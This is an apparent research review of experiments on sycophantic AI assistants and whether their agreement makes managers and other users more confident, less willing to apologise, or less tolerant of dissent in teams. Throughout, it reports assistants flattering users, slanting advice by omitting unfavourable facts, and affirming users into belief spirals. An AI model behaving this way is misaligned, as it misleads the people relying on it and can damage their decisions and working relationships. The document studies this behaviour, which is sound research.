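| Actual slant | Expected slant | Manager ends at | Buyer ends at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 |
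| $10,000 | None | $95,000 | $65,000 | $30,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $105,000 | $55,000 | $50,000 |

The ordinary assistant in the experiment resembles the first row, and the more sycophantic one resembles the third, where the unexpected slant cancels the useful information. Only an assistant far more slanted than its users expect would produce the outcome in the fourth row, the one the experts feared.

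The main result doesn't prove that people discount the assistant's slant. As the second row shows, users who take the assistant entirely at its word also move closer together, because even a slanted estimate lies between their starting points. Better evidence is that participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, as the model predicts if people learn from experience how much to discount. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as being better at asking questions.

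Other evidence suggests that people may not judge the slant well. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, users described agreeable and critical assistants as objective about equally often. LaMontagne cites a survey by the software company SAP in which 74% of top executives trusted AI advice more than advice from family and friends. People can trust an adviser and still allow for its bias, but these findings don't suggest that everyone does.

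The model also depends on an assistant's usual slant staying roughly the same. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the assistant excessively sycophantic. Users who discounted its agreement only as much as before would have discounted it too little. Users noticed this change, but they could miss a smaller one, and a manager who switches to another company's assistant may misjudge it for a while.

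A more serious limitation is that assistants often slant their answers by leaving things out. The manager can knock $10,000 off a hopeful estimate. But if an assistant with access to trade reports mentions Alder's prices and omits its missed deliveries, the manager can't work out what is missing just from knowing that the assistant tends to be agreeable. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this kind of problem in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule in a task based on a classic puzzle, in which people guess what a series of numbers has in common. People tend to test only examples that fit their guess, so a wrong guess can survive many tests. The study compared an ordinary chatbot with two kinds of feedback, one that confirmed the participant's idea and one that could disprove it. Conlon and Schwardmann cite it as evidence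 that AI use may strengthen this confirmation bias.

Repetition could make things worse. The United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false beliefs. The user suggests an idea, the assistant affirms it, the user returns with a bolder version, and the assistant affirms that too. Three-minute chats about unfamiliar decisions give such a spiral little opportunity to develop. There is much more opportunity when a manager discusses the Alder plan with an assistant every evening for a month, particularly if the plan grows from a trial order into a five-year contract. Nobody has yet tested whether experience with the assistant would protect the manager over that period.

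### Why other experiments found more extreme opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, seems to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann. In three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics, sycophantic chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them. The chatbots also made people rate themselves more highly compared with others, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Flattered chief executives overrated their own judgment in a similar way, and this inflated self-image may matter more for tolerance than an opinion on any single plan.

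The two sets of results can both be right, for three reasons.

Rathje and colleagues' effects came from chatbots that the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes in those experiments. The two studies therefore agree that ordinary assistants did not make people more extreme. They differ on engineered sycophancy, which made political attitudes more extreme but, in the decision experiment, only undid the convergence.

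Second, the studies measured different things. Rathje and colleagues asked for opinions on polarised political issues, which people may have held for years and often see as part of their identity. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had never seen their task before, had formed a leaning only a minute earlier, and could earn a few dollars by getting it right. An ordinary purchasing decision is probably closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's task. But a manager who has championed Alder for six months, and whose reputation now depends on it, may be closer to someone defending a political opinion. Krafton's Changhan Kim was not choosing between unfamiliar options either.

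The third reason is that a study comparing an agreeable assistant with a critical one can find a large difference even if the agreeable one hardens nobody's view. Suppose a manager's support for the Alder plan would be 7.0 out of 10 without any advice, 6.8 after talking to an agreeable assistant and 6.0 after talking to a critical one. The agreeable assistant leaves support 0.8 higher than the critical one does, but 0.2 lower than it would be with no assistant. Only the second comparison shows whether using the agreeable assistant made the manager more attached to the plan.

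Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss subjects such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their minds, but those who talked to the version told to put accuracy first were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who talked to the ordinary model. The experiment had no group that went without a chat, so it can't show whether the ordinary model preserved people's confidence or merely failed to reduce it. With only about 50 people for each version, it could also have missed moderate effects on opinion.

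A firm deciding whether to give managers an assistant should compare having one with having no AI. A firm choosing how to configure the assistant should compare an agreeable version with a critical one. If managers consult the assistant instead of the buyer, the best comparison would be a conversation with the buyer, which none of these three studies included.

What each study compared sycophantic assistants with also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether users want sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred an agreeable assistant to one that told them they were in the wrong. Naveed and Fain's participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the two openly sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant slightly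 less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. The results suggest that people dislike criticism but gain little from more flattery than ordinary assistants already give. Companies would then have little reason to make assistants either more sycophantic or as critical as a good colleague.

That preference could do harm only if criticism improves the work. In Naveed and Fain's other experiment, 198 people drafted two complaint emails, one to a shop and one to a property manager, and revised them with feedback from the assistant. People given the accuracy-first version added more text than those given the mildly sycophantic one, but their final emails were not measurably better. That result may not extend to work such as a plan to change suppliers, which requires more judgment than a clear complaint about noisy neighbours.

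### Less extreme but more confident

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that after talking to the ordinary assistant, participants were more confident that their final choice, often a more moderate one, was the best for them. This does not mean they became surer of their first opinion. The researchers separately asked how certain participants were that the right answer lay above or below a set point, and on that measure the ordinary assistant did not push people with opposite leanings further apart.

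Some of that confidence was justified, because participants' choices had improved on tasks with a correct answer. But they also became more confident on matters of taste or values, where there was no way to check whether their choices had improved. A talk with a knowledgeable friend might have had the same effect, since people usually feel better about a decision after discussing it.

For a manager, the two changes could work against each other. Suppose the assistant mentions that new suppliers often deliver late, and the manager cuts Alder's share of the order from 70% to 66%. The plan is now slightly closer to what the buyer would want. But the manager also feels they have considered the risks, and See and colleagues found that people who are more confident in their own judgment take less advice. When the buyer says that Alder missed several deliveries, the manager may answer that they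 already allowed for delays. An assistant could improve a plan and still make the manager less willing to accept a colleague's improvements. Whether it does is unknown, because the participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment made their final choices alone, and nobody objected to those choices.

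## Whether people validated by AI treat those who disagree differently

The dispute about managers depends mostly on the third step, whether people who become surer of themselves also become harsher toward those who disagree. Two research teams with some members in common have tested this step using quarrels and worries from private life. One found that people were less willing to apologise after using an agreeable assistant than after using a critical one. The other found that people who used an agreeable assistant blamed the other person no more than those who used a neutral one.

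### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues, who compared how often 11 models approve of their users, also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each participant read a randomly assigned reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it, as the Reddit readers had. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, and rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends.

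In the third experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real quarrel of their own that resembled one of four examples, such as leaving someone out. Cheng and colleagues explain in the 2025 preprint that they chose ambiguous and fairly minor situations so that opinions could still shift and the conversation would cause little distress. Participants then discussed the quarrel in an eight-round live chat with an AI assistant that either endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do or disapproved of them.

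The Decoder describes two sample chats. In one, the agreeable assistant backed a user's decision not to invite a sister and praised the user's efforts to communicate. In the other, the critical assistant said excluding a brother was unjustified and pressed the user to consider his side.

The table shows how far people who received agreement differed from those who received criticism, in points on seven-point scales.

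| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people could weigh the assistant's opinion against their own memories. The percentages imply that people who talked to the critical assistant rated themselves at about 4.2, near the middle of the scale, and those who talked to the agreeable one at about 5.2. The published confidence intervals imply a d of roughly 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.3 for willingness to make amends. The choice of assistant therefore affected how people judged their own conduct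 more than what they intended to do for the other person. Those intentions matter more in a team, because colleagues can't see how right someone feels.

Both are only statements of opinion and intention. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reused the questions and printed them in full in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Willingness to make amends is the average of three ratings: one for "I should apologize for what happened", one for doing something to make it better, and one for changing aspects of oneself so that it wouldn't happen again. In an exploratory analysis of the letters, which are closer to behaviour, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

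In the imagined disputes, Reddit's readers had at least agreed that the writer was at fault, but nobody had judged the real conflicts. The critical assistant disapproved anyway, so some of the people it made more willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong. A manager who apologised to every employee they overruled would handle dissent no better than one who never apologised.

In the experiments, a warm, human-sounding style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. But agreeable replies were much less likely to mention the other person or how they might see things. Cheng and colleagues suspect that this narrows people's attention to their own side, although they did not test the explanation separately. If they are right, the reply's opening praise would be less of a problem for the purchasing manager than its failure to ask why the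 buyer might be worried.

Agreement swayed participants about equally whether they believed the reply came from a person or an AI, although they trusted the reply more and rated the same words more highly when they thought a person had written it. People who considered the adviser objective were swayed more. The similar effect supports the analogy between assistants and human flatterers where it looked weakest, though a single reply from a stranger is very different from years of deference by colleagues.

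### Knowing that the assistant flatters

Many managers know that assistants tend to agree with them, and may think that knowing this protects them. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a version of that idea on 2,610 people, who discussed a real conflict in the same kind of eight-round chat. Everyone used an assistant instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. The groups differed only in the banner above the chat. One group saw no banner, and another read that the chatbot was AI. A third also read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

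The two explicit warnings made people trust the assistant slightly less and see it as slightly less objective. They did not reliably change how right people felt (d = −0.08 and −0.09) or how willing they were to make amends (d = 0.06 and −0.01). A small benefit is still possible, because the confidence intervals for feeling right extend to −0.19 and −0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The experiment also had no group with a less agreeable assistant, so it can't show how much influence there was for the warnings to remove. A reduction of 0.09 would undo about a seventh of the difference between agreement and criticism in the earlier live chat.

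Conlon and Schwardmann suggested that people in their decision experiment allowed for the assistant's bias, which seems to conflict with this. The tasks may explain the difference, because it is easier to correct an inflated estimate of savings than to work out how much less justified to feel about having snapped at someone.

### Three weeks of agreement about private life

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied how people regard those closest to them, rather than how they handle a particular quarrel. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. The agreeable assistant supported the user's views and reasoning, while a neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side. Because ordinary models tend to side with the user, the researchers made the neutral assistant by having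 a model write a normal reply and then removing any validation in a second pass. Two of the studies also included a challenging assistant, which questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments.

The first study asked 228 people what they would want when seeking advice about a personal situation. They valued understanding and recognition of their strengths much more from people close to them than from AI, but valued practical information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the assistants. The agreeable assistant gave them more emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), which the first group had valued more from people close to them. They did not find it significantly more informative (d = 0.07).

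In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to, talked to an assistant, and then said how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who had talked to the agreeable assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). Nobody then had the conversation, so the study does not show whether the person was harder to talk to or whether participants would have skipped the conversation.

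The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, recruited to match the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. People with an assistant had 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be acting unwisely, so that uncritical support could do harm. Another group had no assistant. The table compares people who had the agreeable assistant with those who had the neutral one.

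| Outcome | Difference with the agreeable assistant | d |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | Smaller | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | Lower | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No reliable difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No reliable difference | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No reliable difference | 0.01 |
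| Rating oneself above the average person | No reliable difference | 0.06 |
| Rating oneself above the people in one's life | Higher, but could be chance (p = 0.08) | 0.11 |

Satisfaction averaged 5.51 out of 7 with the agreeable assistant and 5.70 with the neutral one. The preference for friends over AI narrowed by 0.37 points on a similar scale. Both differences are small, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure. They also measured it during the three weeks, when the group without AI answered no surveys, so the result does not show that using an agreeable assistant lowers satisfaction compared with using none.

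The psychologist Anat Perry argues that constant approval changes what people expect from others, which predicts something like the lower satisfaction. People with the agreeable assistant felt almost as well understood by it as by their friends, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Although they did not feel less understood by their friends, this narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction, perhaps because friends seemed less special by comparison.

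Intellectual humility, roughly the recognition that one's own views may be wrong, is the outcome closest to tolerance for disagreement, and it did not change. With about 340 people in each group, the study would probably have detected a change much larger than a d of 0.15. This is evidence against the view that a few weeks of agreement make people closed-minded. However, people rated themselves, and someone can sincerely describe themselves as open to correction and then bristle when a junior colleague corrects them.

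The results on self-image are also weaker than those of Rathje and colleagues, who found that flattering chatbots raised people's opinion of themselves. The closest result here is in the last row of the table, and chance could reasonably explain it.

In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three assistants without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, compared with about a third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. None of the three was an ordinary assistant, so the result does not show that people want more flattery than they already get.

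### Why people apologised less but blamed no more

Ibrahim and colleagues ran an additional experiment with 1,099 people to test whether the lower satisfaction arose because the assistant had turned people against those they were in conflict with. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the agreeable assistant blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

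This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiments. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on Cheng and colleagues' paper, told Stanford that sycophancy was making users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". The conflict is unlikely to be due to a small sample. If the 1,099 people were divided evenly between two assistants, the experiment had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, and the earlier live chat produced larger effects.

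The studies' different comparison groups are a better explanation. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) sorts replies to people in conflict into critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. On this scale, Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic replies with critical ones, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared them with neutral ones. A critical reply, such as telling someone they were unfair to their brother, gives them a reason to apologise, so the gap between critical and sycophantic replies could be large even if agreement has little effect by itself.

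In the three-week study, people with the agreeable assistant also felt more certain of their perspectives than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one.

Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group, however, because when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. Someone who describes excluding a sister and gets a balanced discussion of family gatherings may conclude that they did nothing wrong. If so, Ibrahim and colleagues compared strong approval with weaker approval, which would hide part of the harm. Their participants rated the two assistants differently for recognition, but an assistant that withholds praise can still reassure people by not objecting.

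The research teams also asked different questions. Someone can feel entirely right to have kept a party small without blaming the sister for being hurt. In a team, a manager may likewise think "I was right to cut her off, we were out of time" and bear the buyer no grudge, but still not apologize to her. An experiment with critical, neutral and agreeable assistants, and a group with no assistant, could separate these explanations if it asked all participants about both fault and making amends.

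If criticism is what made people more willing to apologise, a manager loses that benefit by consulting an assistant that merely agrees instead of a frank colleague who would have said "You were rough on her." The manager loses little if they would otherwise have thought about the meeting alone.

In a study by Yu and Rau, around 1,000 people read replies to conflicts at work or in private life. The replies varied across five levels of agreement, and trust was highest towards the middle and lower at both ends. Managers may therefore rely most on an assistant that agrees politely and in moderation, but the experiments on amends and blame did not test mild agreement separately.

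### Contradiction from an AI and feelings about opponents

Political experiments measure more directly how people feel about those who disagree with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that represented either their own political side or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with talking to a chatbot from their own side that agreed, the other three conversations all reduced affective polarisation, the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other.

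The reasons differed, though. People felt warmer towards the other side after talking to an opponent, whether or not the opponent agreed with them, although the researchers are cautious about the result for opponents who disagreed. When an ally disagreed, the difference shrank because people felt colder towards their own side. A manager whose assistant contradicted them might likewise treat loyal and dissenting staff more equally without becoming kinder to the dissenters.

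*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that people who argued for their own position while an AI argued against it softened their stance and came to see opponents more favourably. Their affective polarisation fell more than that of people who wrote an essay without AI (d = 0.33). The researchers warn that limited statistical power and differences in design weaken their comparisons between AI and non-AI groups.

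Neither result shows that agreement makes people more hostile, since the first experiment used agreement as its baseline and the second compared argument with an essay. The results do suggest that a manager who argues with an assistant could become fairer to human critics. With an assistant that always agreed, the manager would miss that opportunity, even if the agreement did no harm. The political opponents in these studies were also a general category, whereas the buyer is one person whose strengths and faults the manager knows well.

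### From friends and partners to subordinates

The live chats about quarrels most closely resemble the evening after the meeting, when the manager feels uneasy about having answered the buyer curtly and asks an assistant whether that was unfair. If the assistant points out that the meeting was running late, the manager may let the matter drop without apologizing. An apology the next morning would have shown the buyer, and colleagues who had watched, that raising the missed deliveries was acceptable after all. The experiments provide much less evidence about the moment when she first objects, because no participant had to respond to a real opponent.

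A manager's power would probably enlarge the effect. A friend who gets no apology can complain, stay away or tell mutual friends, any of which may prompt second thoughts. The buyer depends on her manager for her pay review and may say nothing. In interviews for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a manager imagined behaving badly in a team chat when "no one's willing to call me out of it". Managers can't count on their staff to correct an opinion that an assistant has inflated, so even a small loss of willingness to make amends could last longer at work.

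Managers may also see an assistant as more objective about work than about a family quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement swayed people more when they thought the adviser was objective. If that holds for business questions, the buyer would seem to her manager to be disputing the facts rather than the manager's opinion.

The need to feel understood should matter less at work. People in Ibrahim and colleagues' first study wanted understanding and recognition from those close to them, and the agreeable assistant competed with those people in providing it. A manager mostly needs the buyer to know things. The agreeable assistant was no more informative than the neutral one, so it should not make the buyer's knowledge of Alder less valuable by comparison. This is a good reason to expect a smaller loss of satisfaction with other people at work, except among managers who look to their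 staff for reassurance.

A manager also has a duty to decide. In a quarrel between friends, refusing to give way can itself be the offence, but a manager who hears the buyer out and still chooses Alder has nothing to apologise for. Such a manager would wrongly appear intolerant on the scales for feeling right and making amends. The duty to decide also gives some protection against intolerance, because the manager must explain what went wrong if Alder delivers late. Remembering the buyer's warning may then make the manager more open to the next objection, by more than any conversation with an assistant made them less open to the last one.

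Working together repeatedly could weaken or strengthen the effect. A manager who has worked with the buyer for five years knows how often her warnings proved right, which should limit how much an assistant can damage her standing. But they also meet every day, so a coolness too slight to measure after one chat could recur in dozens of meetings, and she would have many chances to notice it.

The effects on expected effort and on having talked enough were somewhat larger when people had named a friend or relative (d of 0.21 and 0.29) than when they had named a romantic partner. But how close people felt to the person they named made no clear difference, so these results don't support the inference that AI agreement does more damage to less intimate ties and would therefore affect colleagues or subordinates even more.

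The feeling of having talked enough seems the most likely of these effects to occur at work, because it doesn't require intimacy. A manager who has spent half an hour discussing the Alder plan with an AI assistant may find a second discussion tedious, whoever proposes it. The manager would then ask less, and perhaps listen less patiently, even if their opinion of the buyer hasn't changed.

### What people at work report

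No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have given managers an agreeable assistant and then had a subordinate disagree with them. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) concerns how models reply when a manager's request rests on a false premise, such as an impossible sales target, not how the manager then treats people who disagree. Yu and Rau's participants read about conflicts at work, but rated the assistant rather than the colleague in the story.

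In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people at Microsoft and surveyed 1,534. Some participants, who use AI tools at work, expected that a colleague's normal objections could start to seem impolite once people are used to more agreeable AI. Perry makes the same prediction, but no one measured whether it had come true. Choudhuri and colleagues leave open whether working with an agreeable AI changes people's willingness to engage with human disagreement.

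Asked what counts as good and bad practice with AI, about one respondent in six in the same survey objected to colleagues who treat a model's answer as settling the matter. One described a colleague who asked an AI for a legal analysis and ended up "arguing with me based on that, in my area of expertise", which the respondent found insulting. This colleague met human disagreement after consulting an AI and used the AI's answer to resist it.

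That colleague could have relied on the model's authority without feeling flattered or unusually sure of themselves, and an accurate, neutral assistant could be used in the same way. The survey also asked what people consider bad practice, not how often they encounter it. Still, the case is closer to the purchasing manager's meeting than a quarrel between siblings is. If the manager answers the warning about Alder with "I checked, and the AI says they're reliable", the buyer has to argue against both her superior and an AI that nobody else in the room can question.

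## What happens when an AI joins the group discussion

A manager who says "I checked, and the AI says they're reliable" is reporting a conversation that nobody else saw. If the firm puts the assistant in the team's group chat instead, the buyer can read what it wrote about Alder and ask what that was based on. But if the assistant praised the manager's plan in front of the whole team, the buyer would have to contradict both of them to object. She might find it easier to speak if the assistant questioned the plan.

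Experiments on groups that include an AI mostly examine whether people feel able to object, which is the fourth step of the chain. A few also examine the fifth step, whether decisions improve. None involved a manager who had grown used to an agreeable assistant.

### Teammates who encourage and teammates who object

For *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 adults from an online panel into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat. The groups ranked supplies for surviving a winter crash, discussed whom a self-driving car should protect, or invented a film plot. Some groups were entirely human, and others included one or two AI agents that posted under ordinary names such as Kevin or Stuart. The researchers did not tell participants that AI might be involved.

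Supportive agents encouraged people, affirmed their contributions and steered towards agreement. Contrarian agents questioned assumptions and challenged emerging consensus. Participants then rated psychological safety on Edmondson's scale. Two raters who did not know which groups included AI scored how well members shared ideas, engaged with each other and built towards a conclusion.

| Two people with one AI agent, compared with three people | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
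|---|---|---|
| Supportive agent | +0.15 (could be chance) | +0.59 |
| Contrarian agent | −0.67 | −0.86 |

The figures are in standard deviations, so they can be read much like d. But the statistical model let the effects differ between tasks, so the figures may not be averages over all three tasks. For people alone with two contrarian agents, safety was 0.88 lower. These are large effects for a ten-minute chat. Still, people with a contrarian teammate did not feel unsafe in absolute terms. In the film task, their median score works out at about 5.0 out of 7 per statement, compared with about 5.7 for people with a supportive teammate.

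The items on the safety scale are about "this team", and the contrarian agent was one of its three members. Someone who reported that members reject others may have been accurately describing the agent while feeling free to disagree with their other teammate. Yan and colleagues did not report how often people objected. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) comes closer, with message counts from a similar experiment. The median was 10 messages per person without AI, 12 with a supportive agent and 11 with a contrarian one, differences that could easily be due to chance. The contrarian agent apparently didn't silence people, although message counts don't show whether they objected or gave in.

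The contrarian agents also used more negative and moralising language than people did, and much less positive language. But their wording accounted for little of the drop in safety, and Yan and colleagues suspect that timing and turn-taking mattered more. The agents checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting each time. That is roughly a dozen messages in ten minutes, and a human colleague who objected that often would also make people wary.

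One result favours the contrarian agents. In the survival task, people who had worked with a contrarian agent improved their own rankings by about 0.9 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. But people who had worked with two supportive agents also improved more than the all-human groups, by about 0.6. The gain may therefore have come from information the AI supplied about surviving in the cold rather than from its disagreement.

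Participants recognised only 31% of the agents as AI and mistook 28% of the humans for AI, so they were close to guessing. The experiment therefore mainly shows how people respond to a teammate who could be human. A firm would normally label its assistant, and people may give less weight to what they know a machine wrote. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants were less inclined to adopt a description if they thought an AI had produced it, although they were drawn towards descriptions close to the group's norm. Their task was to agree on wording, and it did not include a dissenter who might need protection.

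Ten minutes is long enough to show that one member's manner can quickly change how safe others feel, but too short for a group to form the kind of shared belief Edmondson studied. The participants were strangers with no boss, no reputation to protect and no future meetings. Over a year, a team might learn that a contrarian AI's objections aren't hostile, or might stop listening to them.

### One junior and three seniors

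In a 2026 experiment, Lee and colleagues put 96 Koreans into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" chosen at random. The groups had 20 minutes to decide whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The researchers told the seniors to protect the company's stability and the junior to prove themselves with a bold choice, so the junior usually began as the only dissenter. Disagreeing also put the junior's bonus at risk because the seniors would decide whether the junior deserved it, although the researchers eventually paid everyone the same.

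Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an agent labelled as AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it objections privately, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this channel, so the seniors, who controlled the junior's bonus, couldn't tell whether an objection came from the junior or the AI.

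The table shows the juniors' average ratings on seven-point scales, with standard deviations in brackets where available, and how much they typed.

| | No AI (24 juniors) | AI counterarguments (12) | Counterarguments and rewording (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 (2.05) | 4.08 (2.15) | 3.17 (1.53) |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 (2.23) | 2.92 (2.19) | 4.42 (2.02) |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
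| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

With counterarguments alone, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. One said that because the AI was dissenting too, they no longer felt like the only one standing out. Another found the atmosphere more fluid and looked at the seniors' view again, so the AI's challenge could also make the dissenter reconsider. Across the experiment, the final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, which suggests that a better atmosphere did not give juniors much more influence.

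Rewording was meant to protect juniors, but they felt less safe with it. They typed more but sent no more messages, so "higher participation" here means somewhat longer messages. Even that increase is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The interviews suggest why the channel backfired. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Juniors lost nothing when the seniors ignored a counterargument the AI had invented, but when the counterargument was their own, they watched it fail and couldn't defend it without giving themselves away. Some juniors also found the channel tiring because they had to follow the discussion, write to the agent and wait for its next turn, by which time the group might have moved on.

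Twelve juniors is a small sample, and their answers varied widely. A standard deviation of about 2 on a seven-point scale means that some felt very safe and others hardly safe at all. If one junior had answered 7 instead of 1, the average would have risen by half a point. The baseline of 4.25 is an average over all 24 juniors, so comparing it with either AI condition partly compares different people.

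*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, helps with that last problem because it reported on 12 groups that used only the counterarguments. The juniors' safety scores with the AI have the same mean (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) in both papers, so the later experiment appears to include the earlier groups. If it does, the papers provide one piece of evidence about counterarguments rather than two.

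The 2025 paper gives a baseline of 3.67 for the juniors in the counterargument group. Since all 24 juniors averaged 4.25, those who later used the rewording channel must have started at 4.83. Measured from these baselines, safety rose by about 0.4 with counterarguments, which could easily be chance, and fell by about 1.7 with rewording. In the 2026 paper's model, the fall was 1.4 and very unlikely to be chance. Rewording probably made these juniors feel less safe, but how much less is very uncertain.

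### How much challenge a group will accept

The 2025 paper also proposes a trade-off between critical thinking and satisfaction. A moderate amount of challenge makes a group think harder and decide better, and its members keep using the AI because they are pleased with the result. Too much challenge tires and annoys them. They enjoy the discussion less and start to ignore the AI or stop using it, and their decisions get worse again.

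The researchers call this model theoretical and say they have not validated it. In their experiment, satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 across all participants, and satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89, while mental workload did not reliably change. These results fit the favourable half of the model. But every group received about the same amount of challenge, so the experiment can't show how much is too much. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of critical thinking, since a group can be satisfied with a bad decision.

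Yan and colleagues' contrarian agents may have crossed that line. They posted around a dozen times in ten minutes. In the experiment with juniors, participants sent about 14 messages each and the agent spoke after every eight messages, so it would have posted about seven times in 20 minutes, or roughly a third as often. That agent also acknowledged the other view before questioning it, and everyone knew it was an AI. Any of these differences could explain why only the contrarian agents lowered safety. Researchers would need to vary them separately to find out which matters.

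Even the gentler agent lost its effect as discussions went on. One senior said it was a useful trigger at first, but that they increasingly tended to ignore it. If that happens within 20 minutes, a critical assistant that impresses a team in the first week may no longer influence it by the tenth.

### Five weeks with the same AI teammate

Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, followed 48 American undergraduates in 17 teams that worked with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy over five weekly sessions of about ten minutes. In nine teams, the agent challenged quick agreement, for example with what-if questions. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged overlooked contributions. The researchers barred this supportive agent from evaluating ideas, so it behaved more like a considerate discussion leader than an assistant that endorses its user's plans. A technical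 fault spoiled one session, and the main results cover the other four.

Students rated the challenging agent as more helpful in all four sessions, by a wide margin (Hedges' g, a measure similar to d, was 1.57). They also rated how well their own team combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and addressed disagreements. Teams with the supportive agent at first rated their teamwork lower than teams with the challenging agent did, but by the last session they rated it higher. This reversal is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015), but its size is very uncertain with so few teams, and answers to the three teamwork questions were only modestly consistent with each other.

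The study also bears on whether habits formed with AI spread to people. Students seemed to use more social language with the supportive agent, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.095). It was there in the first session and did not grow over the weeks. This pattern fits a gradual change in manners less well than it fits what linguists call accommodation, the tendency of speakers to adjust their language to the person they are talking to.

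Students also talked to the agent differently than they talked to each other, expressing less agreement and using less social language. Agreement among students seemed to grow in teams with the supportive agent, but the increase disappeared when the researchers used a validated list of agreement words. The study therefore gives no solid evidence that an encouraging AI made people more agreeable with each other or less tolerant of disagreement. However, it covered only five short sessions, which is little exposure compared with a manager's daily use.

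The supportive agent may have helped slowly, as quiet members learned that the team would listen. Nixon and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the teams bonded over an irritating teammate. Some students called the agent an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man", and the teams that found it least helpful tended to improve most (a correlation of 0.64). A manager who consults an overly positive assistant alone has no teammates to laugh about it with or to point out that it sounds like a cheerleader.

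Every group had an AI, so it is unclear whether either agent was better than none. The researchers surveyed students' tolerance for disagreement only once, before the sessions began. A second survey at the end and a comparison group without an AI would have tested directly whether working with an AI changes that tolerance.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

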